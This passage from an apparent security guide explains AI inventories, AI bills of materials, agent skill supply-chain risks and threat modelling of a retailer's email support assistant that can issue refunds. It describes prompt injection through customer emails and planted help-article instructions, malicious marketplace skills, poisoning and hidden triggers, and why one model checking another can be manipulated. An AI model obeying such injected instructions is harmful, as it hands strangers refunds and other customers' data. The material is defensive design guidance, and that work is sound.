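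Participants also didn't always follow their own advice. All but one distrusted the companies that provide language models, and almost all thought that hosting a model on their own machines would easily reduce the risk of leaks. Yet 19 of the 25 used commercial cloud models in their work. Another security chief reported that employees forwarded data to private email accounts to enter it into ChatGPT. If security specialists accept these compromises under competitive pressure, a product team with a launch date will probably accept them too.

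### What the law changes

Legal duties could give model reviews the priority they lack. Some participants in the 2023 study had taken security courses only because clients or government agencies demanded them, although the courses didn't cover attacks on models. Companies also gave priority to certificates they needed to win business.

The EU's AI Act, for example, requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of cybersecurity, including, where appropriate, measures against poisoned training data and inputs designed to cause errors. Providers must also keep technical documentation. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment in force since July 2026 has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their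 own EU safety rules.

The delay gives companies more time to prepare, but it also weakens the case for paying for a review now. A manager launching a product in early 2027 can no longer justify the review by citing high-risk duties that will apply at launch. Companies whose products will still be on sale in 2028 have more reason to start early, since adding controls to a finished design is usually expensive.

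The postponement probably changes little for the retailer, because a customer-support assistant would not normally count as high-risk, so the deadline would not have led the retailer to fund a review of it. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, is the stronger legal argument for examining the assistant today, because it already requires appropriate security for the personal data in customers' emails.

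Complying with a law also requires someone inside the company who can act on it. *Detective Work We Shouldn't Have to Do* (2026) cites research finding that governance often fell to informal "compliance champions", who translated between lawyers and engineers but had few resources and no formal authority to order a team to do what the law required.

### What documents can and cannot fix

Appel argues that, without adequate standards, the security of machine-learning systems depends largely on what individual practitioners happen to know. Better documents would reduce that dependence. Documents are also cheap compared with specialists, so it is worth separating what they could contribute at the retailer from what would need money or authority.

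| Barrier | What a document could supply | What needs money or authority |
|---|---|---|
| Divided ownership | A named owner for each part and for the whole path from email to refund | Making another team change its code |
| Too few security engineers | A current diagram and a prepared set of questions | Hours for the review and the repairs |
| No release gate | A rule on which changes need a review, such as any new tool | Delaying a launch |
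| Ordinary contracts and reticent suppliers | Standard questions on model changes, data retention and testing | Insisting on answers, or paying to switch supplier |
| Unapproved tools | A short list of permitted tools and data | An approved tool that staff want to use |

Documents may help less than the middle column suggests. One of the Dutch specialists doubted that teams read the training material they received, and others said teams lacked the confidence to start threat modelling without a security expert present. Shorter guidance might help with the first problem. For the second, *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* recommends giving developers ready-made protections, such as isolated environments they can add with a simple API call, rather than making further demands for secure development. Participants in the study by Mink and colleagues similarly wanted defences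 built into the libraries and cloud platforms they already used.

An existing team can have the authority to require a review, so a new AI security department isn't necessary. The retailer's payments team already decides which software may call the refund function. Without knowing anything about how the model works, it could refuse the assistant access until someone has reviewed the limits on its refunds, including a monthly total.

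## How can a team find and list its AI components?

The payments team can withhold access only from software it knows about, and the retailer may have AI components that don't handle payments. Someone has to look for all the retailer's AI components, record what a security reviewer needs to know about each, and update the entries as the systems change. An organisation's list of its AI components, with their owners, data, permissions and suppliers, is called an AI inventory.

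### Seven places to look

AI components leave different traces depending on how they entered the company. A developer's call to a hosted model appears in source code and a paid subscription appears in the accounting records, but an employee's use of a free chatbot appears in neither.

| Where to look | What it finds | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Source code and dependency lists | Client libraries, model names, prompts, tool definitions | Bought software, and code in places nobody scanned |
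| Model registries | Models the company trained, adapted or downloaded, with versions | Hosted models, and any model a developer never registered |
| Cloud bills and API keys | Paid use of hosted models, and usually the account that pays | Free services, personal accounts, and what the model is for |
| Network traffic | Connections from company machines to known AI suppliers | Private devices, and calls that another supplier makes from its own servers |
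| Identity logs | AI applications that staff have allowed into mail, files or calendars | Text that staff copy and paste, and programs that share one login |
| Purchasing records | Contracts, suppliers and the person who asked for the product | Free tools, and AI features that a supplier added after signing |
| Interviews | Purpose, workarounds and planned changes | Whatever people forget or prefer to hide |

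Code scans are the easiest of these to automate. Drako's *Agent BOM*, the documentation of a small open-source tool, describes a scanner that parses a project's source code without running it. The scanner lists agents, tools, models and system prompts, and notes whether each tool can reach the file system, use the network or run code. It also lists servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside tools and data. But it recognises models by names written in the code, so it would probably miss a model whose name the program reads from a settings file at startup.

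Another open-source project's documentation, *AI governance control plane*, recommends building the inventory from scans of code and employees' computers, then adding evidence from running systems, collected by a gateway (a server through which the company routes its calls to models and tools). This order makes sense for a busy team because scans require no change to software in use. A gateway shows actual use, but only for the calls that pass through it.

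The retailer, which thinks its support assistant is its only AI system, might start with the invoices and API keys that its finance and cloud staff already hold. Suppose the model supplier's account has two keys. The team searches the code and traces one to the support assistant. The other isn't in any repository, but the team asks around and learns that a marketing analyst uses it in a spreadsheet to summarise product reviews. In the identity log, the team finds a meeting-notes app that can read the shared support inbox. A support agent then mentions a fourth AI system, the summary feature in the helpdesk software, which the software's supplier switched on in an update.

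Interviews matter most for the last kind of discovery, and they depend on honest answers. Many employees hide their use of AI, so promising that nobody will get into trouble for an answer probably helps more than a longer questionnaire.

### What to write down

Besides the names of the product, model and supplier, a security reviewer has to know what an attacker could put into an AI component and what the component could then do.

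Some of the necessary fields are easy to confuse. "Data read" means what the component receives in normal use, while "data reachable" means everything its credentials let it fetch. Similarly, the people who use a component may be a much smaller group than those who can influence its input.

A complete record for the support assistant might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Answers customers' emails, 2 million messages a month |
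| Owner | Head of support products for the whole path from email to refund; payments team for the refund function; support staff for help articles |
| Model and version | Hosted model, fixed to a dated version until the supplier retires it |
| Supplier | Model company, under contract; has not yet answered how long it keeps messages |
| Data read | The email, passages from help articles, the order the customer mentions |
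| Data reachable | Every customer's orders, because the lookup account has no restriction by customer |
| Tools and permissions | Order lookup (read only); refunds of up to €100 each, a limit the refund code enforces; no monthly total |
| Who can influence the input | Anyone with the support address; staff who edit help articles; customers who type delivery notes; the product team, through the system prompt |
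| Where output goes | Customers' inboxes, the payment system, the retailer's logs |
| Approval steps | None up to €100; a person handles anything larger |
| Memory | None |
| Logs | Inputs, tool calls and replies for 90 days at the retailer; unknown at the supplier |
| Last checked | Date, name of the checker, and the changes that require a new check |

The entry for reachable data shows a problem. The assistant needs only one customer's order to answer a complaint, but a manipulated request could make it look up another customer's. The fault is in the database account's permissions, so no description of the model would have revealed it. The retailer can fill in nearly all the rows by talking to three of its own teams, and it can record the answers in a spreadsheet.

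### From parts lists to AI bills of materials

An inventory covers a whole organisation, while an AI bill of materials (AIBOM) lists what one AI system is made of, including its models and datasets. Because AIBOMs are machine-readable, software can check them, for example by searching the AIBOMs of hundreds of systems for a faulty library.

Zhang, Lyu and Habibi Gharakheili (2026), in *A Survey on Mapping Digital Systems with Bill of Materials*, trace the bill of materials to engineering drawings from the First World War that itemised the parts of weapons. In the 1960s, IBM built a database to track the millions of parts in the Apollo spacecraft. Software developers adopted the practice when their programs came to consist largely of other people's code. The SPDX format, first released in 2011, records the name, version and licence of each package. OWASP released CycloneDX in 2018 to help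 trace vulnerabilities through a product's dependencies. In 2021, a US executive order required a software bill of materials (SBOM) for software sold to federal agencies.

Log4Shell, a flaw disclosed in December 2021, showed why software bills of materials (SBOMs) are useful. According to Zhang and colleagues, the flawed component was a hidden dependency in more than 10 million software projects. Companies without accurate SBOMs had to examine their products one at a time instead of searching the lists for the component.

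Both formats now cover AI. CycloneDX 1.5 added fields for model cards and data in June 2023, and SPDX 3.0 introduced profiles (sets of fields for one kind of component) for AI models and datasets in 2024.

It is less clear how well the two formats serve security. In *AI Bill of Materials and Beyond*, Nathanson, Lee and colleagues (2025) at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory compared both with their own list of security fields for language models. SPDX 3.0 matched the list well on a model's identity and test results, while CycloneDX 1.6 covered very little of it. Neither had explicit fields for security evidence, such as a log of unsafe model files that the loading software had blocked. Because the researchers chose the list themselves, the result doesn't make CycloneDX a poor choice in general. A team that already produces SBOMs will probably do best to stay with whichever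 format its vulnerability scanner can read.

### Filling in the bill automatically

*AIGen* (Pepe, D'Amici and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that generates an SPDX 3.0 bill from records that a machine-learning team may already have. A configuration file assigns each field to one or more collectors, in order of priority. One collector takes versions, training settings and performance figures from MLflow, a platform that records training runs. Others fetch model cards and licences from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, or use the headers of a dataset on the data-sharing site Kaggle to infer what kind of data it holds. For descriptive fields, another collector uses a language model to summarise code and documentation from GitHub.

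If a collector fails or returns nothing, AIGen tries the next one. It then writes the bill and checks it against the standard. If a field is missing, AIGen logs it and continues, and a person can fill it in later.

The researchers tried AIGen on eight open-source projects, including one on chest X-rays and one on air quality. They rated 59% of the 124 fields it generated as perfect and another 32% as good, with only minor omissions. Training settings and performance figures taken directly from structured records were consistently perfect. Descriptive text was harder to generate accurately, because the language model sometimes invented details or lost context in long files. The field for a model's limitations often needed knowledge that wasn't in the project's files.

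These results are encouraging for a first test, but the researchers rated their own tool. They had also added MLflow to the projects' training scripts, which gave AIGen tidier records than many companies would have. They rated only the fields that AIGen produced, so the 91% doesn't measure how many components a bill left out. The retailer would get little from the MLflow collector because it doesn't train any models.

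A bill of materials based only on stored records can also miss what a program loads while it runs. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (Radanliev, Santos and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that scans a program before it starts, then monitors which libraries and models it loads. The researchers tested the system on a model that predicts cancer outcomes, in a simulated secure research environment, and compared it with manual logging and an ordinary SBOM. They report that 96.2% of the system's matches between vulnerabilities and components were correct, and that it reduced manual oversight by 63%.

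But a research job that runs entirely inside one container is an easy case. Most of what matters in the support assistant happens on a supplier's machines or in the payment system. Radanliev and colleagues also note that existing SBOM generators often produce different lists from the same input, so it is worth running two on the same product and comparing the results before trusting either.

### Claims that a buyer can check

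An automatically generated bill of materials can still contain a supplier's false statement. *TAIBOM* (Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with cryptographic hashes, which are short fingerprints that change whenever the file changes. The producers of datasets, training code, configuration files and finished models each compute a hash of what they produce and sign it.

TAIBOM then links the signed records. The record of a trained model points to the data and code that produced it, and the record of a deployed system points to the model and the software that runs it. A buyer can recompute the hash of a file it receives, compare it with the signed hash and follow the links back to the file's origin. If a library used in training turns out to have a vulnerability, the same links show which models were trained with it.

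Safronov and colleagues compared TAIBOM with model cards and with the AI extensions of SPDX and CycloneDX on four tasks: declaring training data, finding poisoned data, detecting tampering and tracing vulnerabilities. They concluded that TAIBOM supported all four and that the others fell short on each. The comparison is qualitative and covers features rather than performance, so a buyer can't use it to estimate how often TAIBOM would catch a real problem.

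The claim about poisoning is the weakest of the four. A customer can use a hash to detect changes made to the data after the producer signed it, but if an attacker poisoned the data before then, the signature is still valid. Safronov and colleagues warn that "trusted" in their sense does not necessarily mean secure. The scheme also requires the producer to take part, and a customer who calls a model by API never receives the model file, so they can't compute its hash.

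### What governments recommend

Official guidance has so far treated AI mainly as an extension of the software bill of materials (SBOM). The Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026) quotes the US cybersecurity agency CISA as saying in 2023 that SBOMs should capture AI models and their dependencies, including data. Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, published *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which set out the concept the G7 countries' agencies agreed on.

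The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) followed in May 2026 with a list of minimum elements, 50 in all, in seven groups:

- the bill itself, including its author, date and signature (10 elements)
- the system as a whole, including its components and data flows (9)
- models (13)
- datasets (10)
- infrastructure (2)
- security properties, such as controls against prompt injection (4)
- performance indicators (2)

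The elements are voluntary. *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), from the French agency ANSSI, also describes the document as likely to be adapted as AI develops.

Nearly half of the elements concern models and datasets, which the retailer knows least about. It could name the model and link to the supplier's documentation, but it has no access to the model file, so under the guidelines it would have to enter "unknown" for the file's hash. The elements for the whole system are easier for the retailer to complete. For example, it could use its own code to describe the data flow between components, including the interfaces of outside services.

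The G7 list has no separate element for a tool's permissions or for human approval, two of the most important rows in the support assistant's record. The working group considered adding the system's level of autonomy, which it thought could help assess the damage from a compromise. It left this out, noting that jurisdictions may deal with autonomy in other ways, such as safety requirements. A retailer that followed the list exactly could therefore produce the same bill of materials for an assistant that drafts refunds as for one that pays them.

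In July 2026, CISA and agencies from more than a dozen other countries updated the general guidance in *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (CISA, 2026). In its version, Australia's agency, ASD's ACSC (2026), advises organisations to start with these elements for any software and notes that AI systems may need more. NIST's Cyber AI Profile, released as a preliminary draft in December 2025, is broader and applies the agency's general Cybersecurity Framework to AI.

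An inventory helps only if somebody uses the data. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group considers a bill of materials insufficient unless it is connected to vulnerability scanners and security advisories. In *Software Transparency Is Changing*, Schleifer (2026) introduces an interview with the SBOM pioneer Allan Friedman by making a similar point, that knowing what is inside software is only the beginning.

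### Agents whose parts change

After release, a conventional program's components stay roughly the same from one day to the next. An agent's components may change, because users can add skills and connectors, and some agents choose among tools as they work. A skill is a third-party extension, such as a code module or a file of instructions, that gives an agent a new ability.

*Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (Bhardwaj, 2026) reports that a single command installed a skill from the marketplace for OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, and that the skill then ran with all of the agent's privileges. Publishers did not have to declare what a skill could access. MCP servers do declare their tools' inputs and outputs, but a server that provides file search may also be able to run arbitrary commands, and the protocol cannot detect this.

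In early 2026, Koi Security found that 341 of the 2,857 skills on the OpenClaw marketplace, about 12%, were malicious. A scan of 98,380 skills across several platforms confirmed only 157 as malicious, less than 0.2%. The difference suggests that the risk depends heavily on where and when a team gets its skills, although the two searches may also have used different standards for calling a skill malicious. Either way, an inventory that lists an agent but not its skills leaves out code that runs with the agent's permissions.

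Bhardwaj's tool, SkillFortify, analyses skills and produces an Agent Skill Bill of Materials in CycloneDX format, which existing compliance software can process. It also writes a lockfile, which fixes the version of each skill, and adds a trust score and the result of the analysis. On a benchmark of 270 malicious and 270 harmless skills that Bhardwaj assembled, the tool raised no false alarms and had an F1 score of 96.15%, which implies that it missed 20 malicious skills. (F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of malicious skills found.) The benchmark tested whether the tool detects malicious skills, so it doesn't show that the bills of materials are complete.

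A lockfile works only while the set of skills stays fixed. The Agent Control Standard, an open-source specification, instead requires an agent to expose a bill of materials that changes as the agent's components do. According to the standard's documentation, the bill covers models, MCP servers, other agents, tools, knowledge sources and memory stores. The standard's design also includes a separate "guardian" agent that can permit, deny or modify each action. People from the security company Zenity helped coordinate the project at its launch, according to Business Wire. In September 2026, the OWASP GenAI Security Project announced that it had received the standard as a donation.

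The bill is at an early stage. As of July 2026, the project's roadmap included only requirements for the bill in version 0.1. Version 1 focuses on building the controls into agents, and software for expressing the bill in CycloneDX or SPDX is planned for version 2. OWASP's *AgBOM with CycloneDX*, still marked as work in progress in August 2026, contains a sample bill for an agent that writes financial summaries. The sample lists the agent's model, its memory store, and a web search tool with its login type and "read-only" scope. OWASP's *AgBOM with SPDX*, the matching page for the other format, contained little more than a request for help in February.

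Until such formats mature, a team can check whether its inventory is current. NHI Management Group's *Agent Control Standard v0.1.0 exposes the runtime governance gap* recommends comparing the models, tools, memory stores and retrieval sources used during a session with those in the inventory. The retailer could do this from its logs. If last week's tool calls include a function that isn't in the inventory, the inventory is out of date.

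Comparing logs finds changes after they happen. The retailer could catch some earlier if the rule that sends changes such as new tools to review also required someone to update the record. Permissions are harder to track because they can change without a release. An administrator who gives the order-lookup account the right to edit orders changes what the assistant can do without changing its code. A regular check of the account's actual rights would catch this. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continues a NIST series on how to identify agents and control what they may access.

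### Ingredients and how they combine

Nathanson and colleagues discovered the limits of such lists in their first pilot, Smurf, which produced a detailed AIBOM with ten categories of information, from training data to ethical considerations. Many entries relied on statements by the model's publisher that outsiders couldn't verify, and filling in the form by hand took too much work to repeat for many models. Completing the form also didn't ensure that anyone understood the model's security.

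In the second pilot, the researchers applied the AIBOM to OPAL, their laboratory's internal platform for language models, and to Meta's Llama 3.3 models. Many of the questions required information that the publisher had never released. The researchers recommended accepting "Undisclosed by publisher" as an answer and recording a source and a confidence level for every other answer. They also proposed separate questions for a model's developers and for the organisations that deploy it, since a deployer can't answer questions about training. Each question would come with the reason for asking it, an example of a good answer and an action for the reviewer.

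The retailer should record why information is missing, rather than just marking it "unknown". If nobody has asked the supplier how long it keeps messages, the next step is to email the supplier. If the supplier has refused to answer, the retailer can negotiate, send less personal data or look for another supplier.

The main conclusion of the second pilot was that a bill of materials can list an AI system's components but not how they interact to create vulnerabilities. For example, it could correctly describe the support assistant's inbox, model and refund function without showing the path from one to the next. The retailer's record shows part of that path because it has rows for who can influence the input and where the output goes, which a bill of materials would normally lack.

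For the third pilot, the team built the AI Risk Scanning (AIRS) framework, which replaces most of the form with automated tests. In a trial on a compressed version of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, the software blocked a model file in an unsafe format and another in which the researchers had altered a single byte. It also probed for hidden triggers and for signs that test data had leaked into training, but the researchers treat those results as leads for further investigation, not as certification.

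These tests produce better evidence about the model than a publisher's statement does, but AIRS examines only the model's files and its behaviour in isolation. It leaves retrieval connectors and tool calls, the interactions that prompted the change of approach, for later work. The retailer also couldn't run AIRS, because it doesn't have the model's files. The retailer has to trace how an email could lead to a refund through its own design.

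## How do you threat-model a system that contains a model?

A team with an inventory record for the support assistant already knows most of what it needs to diagram the system. The team can then use the diagram to trace how an email could lead to a refund, list what could go wrong at each step and decide what to fix first.

### Drawing the support assistant

Four parties sit outside the retailer's software: the customer, the support staff who edit help articles, the model's supplier and the payment provider. Inside are five processes (mail intake, prompt builder, output handler, order lookup and refund function) and four data stores (the system prompt, the help articles, the orders and the logs). Data moves between them as follows:

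1. The customer's email reaches the mail intake, which passes it to the prompt builder.
2. The prompt builder adds the system prompt, the tool descriptions and passages from the help articles, then sends the whole text to the supplier.
3. The supplier's model returns its output to the output handler.
4. If the output names a tool, the handler calls the order lookup or the refund function. The result goes back to the prompt builder for another round.
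5. If the output is a reply, the handler sends it to the customer.

The logs receive a copy at each step. Microsoft's 2026 guidance, *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems*, recommends modelling the system as it really operates, not the simplified version in design documents. For the retailer, that means reading the code to find out what the prompt builder includes.

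A trust boundary runs between the customer and the mail intake, because anyone can write to the support address. Another separates the article editors from the prompt builder, because people who are allowed to edit articles are not allowed to issue refunds. Personal data crosses the boundary to the supplier, and output comes back across it. There are also boundaries between the output handler and the two tools, and between the refund function and the payment provider.

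The order database is harder to place. It belongs to the retailer, but an order record can contain a delivery note that the customer typed, so the boundary can fall within a single record.

### Why prompt assembly is a boundary

Microsoft calls prompt assembly a "first-class security boundary". Until step 2, the retailer's code can tell the email, the articles and the system prompt apart because they come from different places. Joining them into one text removes that distinction, so any check that depends on who wrote something has to happen in the prompt builder or use a record the builder keeps.

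The combined text deserves only as much trust as its least trustworthy part, and so does the model's output. An NCC Group article on design patterns for AI applications describes polluted data as infectious, because a model that reads it produces untrustworthy output too. If the retailer later gave the assistant a memory, a note saved after one conversation could carry a stranger's instructions into the next, where they would look like the retailer's own record.

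The prompt builder can limit this by attaching a label to each request, outside the text, identifying whose words the request contains. The output handler then makes tools available based on that label. The model never handles the label, so instructions in an email can't make the model change it.

### Six threats and three elements

STRIDE is a checklist that Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg devised at Microsoft in the 1990s. It covers spoofing (pretending to be someone else), tampering, repudiation (denying an action when nobody can prove it), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. The team considers all six threats for each element of the diagram. Here is the result for three elements of the support assistant.

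| Threat | Model call | Retrieval store (help articles) | Refund tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Someone uses a stolen API key | Someone logs in as an editor | Another program uses the assistant's credentials |
| Tampering | Someone changes the system prompt | An editor plants instructions in an article | Wrong output changes the amount or order number |
| Repudiation | Logs don't show which text led to an output | Nobody can tell who edited an article | Nobody can show who authorised a payment |
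| Information disclosure | The supplier keeps customers' messages | An internal draft appears in a reply | An error message confirms that an order exists |
| Denial of service | Very long emails use up the quota | Someone deletes articles the assistant needs | False claims hold up real refunds |
| Elevation of privilege | A customer's text directs the assistant's tools | An editor gains influence over refunds | A customer gets money without a valid claim |

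Most of these cells would look familiar to someone who had never worked with a language model, but prompt injection is harder to classify. It fits better under elevation of privilege than under tampering, because by sending an email the customer gains the use of tools that only the assistant should have. The customer hasn't altered anything and has used the system as the retailer intended.

STRIDE has no category for mistakes that involve no attacker, even when the loss is the same as in an attack, such as when the model misreads an order number and refunds the wrong person. In its 2026 guidance, Microsoft asks teams to include such accidents, among them users relying too heavily on an answer or applying it outside its intended context. According to an opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine, STRIDE also comes from a time when software was deterministic, whereas security teams can offer only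 statistical assurance about AI.

*Taking Maestro in Stride* (2026), from the security testing firm Bishop Fox, says the difficulty is that STRIDE works best when each component keeps one role, while an AI agent can be a process, a data store, a data flow and an actor all at once. Its example is an agent that books business travel. In the simplest version, the agent only passes data between an employee and an internal database, and replacing it with an ordinary program wouldn't materially change the threats. The same substitution can help prioritize the threats in the table above. An instruction planted in a help article can affect a model but would be harmless text to an ordinary program, so a reviewer with little time should check for that threat before stolen passwords.

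Huang (2025) goes further in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, arguing that STRIDE lacks the scope to address data poisoning and other attacks on machine learning. But Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019), in *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies*, had already matched such attacks to familiar ones. They compared targeted poisoning to a compromised computer that stays on the network, and the reconstruction of training data to covert information disclosure. STRIDE's categories can cover most of the new attacks, but they won't help engineers think of attacks they have never heard of.

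### The model as a possible attacker

In the 2024 NCC Group analysis, nccdavid places the model in a threat model as an asset, a control and a threat actor. In the support assistant, the model is mainly the supplier's asset. It is also a control wherever the retailer relies on its judgement to prevent something, for example when the system prompt tells it to refund only damaged goods.

Designers can treat a model as a possible attacker and still use it as a control. Suppose a factory uses a model to shut down production when it detects a danger to life. If the model malfunctions, it could fail to stop the machines. To guard against this, the designers can add fixed checks that halt production under known dangerous conditions, regardless of the model's output.

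The threat-actor position affects the design most. In the analysis's example, an application keeps protected data behind an internal interface that both the public website and a language model can reach. The website lets each user see only their own records, but the model can read several users' financial records because it has to compare them. An attacker who can't get past the website may therefore be able to get the records through the model. The retailer's inventory record showed the same weakness in the account behind its order lookup.

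From this, nccdavid concludes that designers should deny a model any asset they wouldn't give to an attacker, and should match its access to the end user's. Anyone whose text the model reads may be able to steer its output, and no known safeguard inside the model reliably prevents this. That person may therefore be able to reach anything the model can. The model gives them no extra access only if they could already reach all of it on their own.

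Let R be everything the model can read or do while it handles a message, and let P(a) be everything that an untrusted author a could read or do directly. A successful injection gives the author at most the part of R outside P(a), so to guarantee that the author gains nothing, R must lie within P(a). If the input contains text from several untrusted authors, R must be limited to what every one of them could read or do directly. A model that summarises emails from two customers at once should therefore have access to neither customer's orders, since neither may see the other's.

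A model that reads untrusted input should therefore not have access to anything that the input's writer could not access. David C supports a version of this rule that came out of a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista on X. Under that version, a model's privileges drop to those of whichever party's text it is processing. He calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. A confused deputy is a privileged program that someone without its privileges tricks into acting for them. Since there may never be a complete fix, he advises developers to limit what the model can do.

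Following the rule makes the system less useful. As nccdavid acknowledges, the safest design is a model that can only take in and return text, and such a model is of limited use. The retailer also has to decide whose text counts as untrusted. If it included text from its own article editors, who have no right to see customers' orders, the assistant could hardly look up anything. The retailer can reasonably exempt the editors if a second person approves their edits.

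The evidence for the rule is mostly reasoning and professional experience. NCC Group says that its testers have examined dozens of AI applications and that designs that separate trusted from untrusted data have held up in real deployments, but it gives no figures. Brauchler (2025) is blunter in *When Guardrails Aren't Enough* than in his 2024 analysis, which he posted as nccdavid. He calls eliminating prompt injection a lost cause and warns that developers who rely on filters as their main defence give attackers new ways to gain privileges.

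### Applying the rule to refunds

Customers can request a refund but can't issue one to themselves. On a strict reading of the rule, a model that reads their emails should therefore be able to file a refund request but not approve a payment.

The retailer could build this by having the model return an order number, a reason from a fixed list and an amount. The refund code would then check that the sender placed the order, that the retailer has not already refunded it and that the amount doesn't exceed the price. If the claim passes, the code pays up to €100. Otherwise, the claim goes to a person. The assistant still handles the broken kettle in a few seconds, but the decision to pay no longer depends on the model.

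A simple way to test any tool is to imagine it as a form on the retailer's website, with no model involved. The retailer can let the assistant call the tool if it would let any customer use the form, and not otherwise. David C reasons similarly when he equates the impact of prompt injection with the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the tools.

NCC Group's design patterns help only partly. One lets only simple, structured values pass from a model that has read untrusted text to a trusted part of the system. In NCC Group's shopping example, a poisoned product description could then at most suggest the wrong quantity. In a refund, however, the attacker wants to control the number itself, and 100 is a valid number. Restricting the output to a number keeps hidden instructions from spreading, but the system still needs the check against the order to stop the false claim.

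Another pattern uses two instances of a model. One takes requests from the user and can call functions, while the other reads third-party material, such as product reviews, and cannot call functions. This works for a shopping assistant because users are spending their own money. But the retailer's customers are asking for the retailer's money, so the instance without functions should read their emails.

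No code can verify that the kettle was broken. Customers could lie about that long before language models existed, and the retailer presumably already has a policy for it, such as asking for a photograph. The rule only ensures that an injected instruction gets the sender no more than an ordinary lie would.

It also depends on knowing who the author is. People can sometimes forge an email's sender address, so the retailer should send refunds only to the original payment method and order details only to the address on the account.

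### Outsider or insider

In October 2026, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, compared models to powerful insiders, as Constantin reported in *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised* (2026) for The Next Web. He argued that any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or fall under an attacker's control, even without malice. His original post, *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (2026), argues that companies should separate "the supply of intelligence from the authority over it". A company may buy intelligence from a supplier, but its own controls, outside the model, should determine what the model can access and do.

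Comparing a model to an insider assumes more trust than comparing it to an attacker. A company trusts a refund clerk with its money, then limits, records and supervises what the clerk does. Under the NCC Group rule, a model that reads strangers' emails wouldn't get the clerk's powers at all. The rule is the better starting point for the refund tool because a model may obey an instruction hidden in a complaint, which a clerk is unlikely to do. But the assistant still needs some access to be useful, such as permission to send email in the retailer's name, and Nadella's insider comparison helps in deciding how to control that access.

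The two sources also differ on whether one model should check another. NCC Group says that language models should never validate the output of language models, because the checker can be manipulated in the same way. Nadella encourages companies to use models to test and verify each other, but warns that this may create "nested black boxes", where one opaque model checks another. Both want the final limits on access and actions to be outside any model. The retailer could therefore use a second model to flag suspicious emails, as long as no payment depends on that model.

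### Starting from assets

A team can also start from what it wants to protect rather than from a diagram. *Threat Modeling for AI* (Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid, 2025), by three Intel researchers, proposes such a method. It criticizes going through known attacks one by one, because each new attack sends the team back through the whole design.

In one method, the team lists the AI assets at each stage, such as datasets, models, inputs and outputs. For each asset, it records whether an attacker could read it, write to it or only contribute to it, meaning add material without seeing or changing the rest. Separately, the team breaks each known attack down into the abilities it requires. An attack is in scope if an attacker could obtain all of them. When a new attack appears, the team compares its requirements with the existing list.

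The researchers illustrate this with an image classifier that screens advertisements. The attack works only if the attacker can both plant a hidden trigger by contributing images to the training data and later submit an advertisement that contains the trigger. The attacker needs no access to anyone else's data, so a review that looked only for unauthorised reading and writing could miss the attack.

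For the support assistant, the list would show that any customer can add to the model's input but can't write to the system prompt. The researchers advise considering attackers with different levels of access. Otherwise the team might combine a customer's abilities with an article editor's and report an attack that neither could carry out alone.

The team records what it assumes about outside components and why. The researchers accept a producer's reputation as one possible reason for trusting a component. Reputation may be a fair reason to believe that nobody tampered with a model's file, but it gives little assurance against prompt injection, which also affects models from reputable suppliers.

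The paper applies the method to Enterprise RAG, a system that answers questions from company documents, and identifies the filter around the language model as a likely weak point. This example shows that the method can be applied, but not that it finds more threats than STRIDE, because the paper doesn't compare the two. The paper recommends combining the method with attack-by-attack analysis.

### Starting from layers

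Huang's framework, MAESTRO (Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk, and Outcome), which he published through the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry nonprofit, divides an agent system into seven layers:

- foundation models
- data operations
- agent frameworks (the software for building agents)
- deployment and infrastructure
- evaluation and observability
- security and compliance, which cuts across the others
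- the agent ecosystem, where agents meet users and other agents

The team assigns the system's components to the layers, considers the threats Huang lists for each layer, and then looks for attacks that cross layers. In one of his examples, an attacker breaks into the machine that runs an agent and plants data in the agent's store, which corrupts the next version of the model. The team then ranks the threats by likelihood and impact, plans its defences, and monitors the system after release.

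Huang lists about 50 threats across the layers, which is a lot for a single assistant. Several concern agent marketplaces and registries, which the retailer doesn't use, and others concern infrastructure that only the supplier can inspect. It can also be unclear which layer a threat belongs to. Bishop Fox's article puts an agent's excessive permissions in the infrastructure layer in one place and in security and compliance in another. This matters little if one team owns the whole system, but if different teams own the two layers, each may leave the problem to the other.

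Bishop Fox suggests STRIDE for an overview and MAESTRO for a closer look at the AI parts. The Cloud Security Alliance is still revising MAESTRO and released *MAESTRO v2* (2026) for open peer review in June. The new version expands the framework to ten layers in three domains. Leath and Huang (2026), in *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models*, call MAESTRO an excellent conceptual map, but say that the security teams they talk to have agents in production without threat models for them.

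### Microsoft's guidance in 2019 and 2026

Microsoft's two sets of guidance show how much the typical AI system changed in seven years. In 2019, Marshall and colleagues considered data poisoning the greatest security threat in machine learning. They told teams to assume that an attacker had compromised both their training data and its provider. Most of their review questions follow from that assumption, such as how a team would know if someone had poisoned its data, whether it trains on material from users, and whether it could isolate the bad entries and return to an earlier version of the model.

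The questions were meant to let security engineers and data scientists talk to each other without learning each other's jobs. They are still good questions for a company that trains models, but the retailer could answer hardly any of them. The guidance also predates the term "prompt injection", which was coined in 2022.

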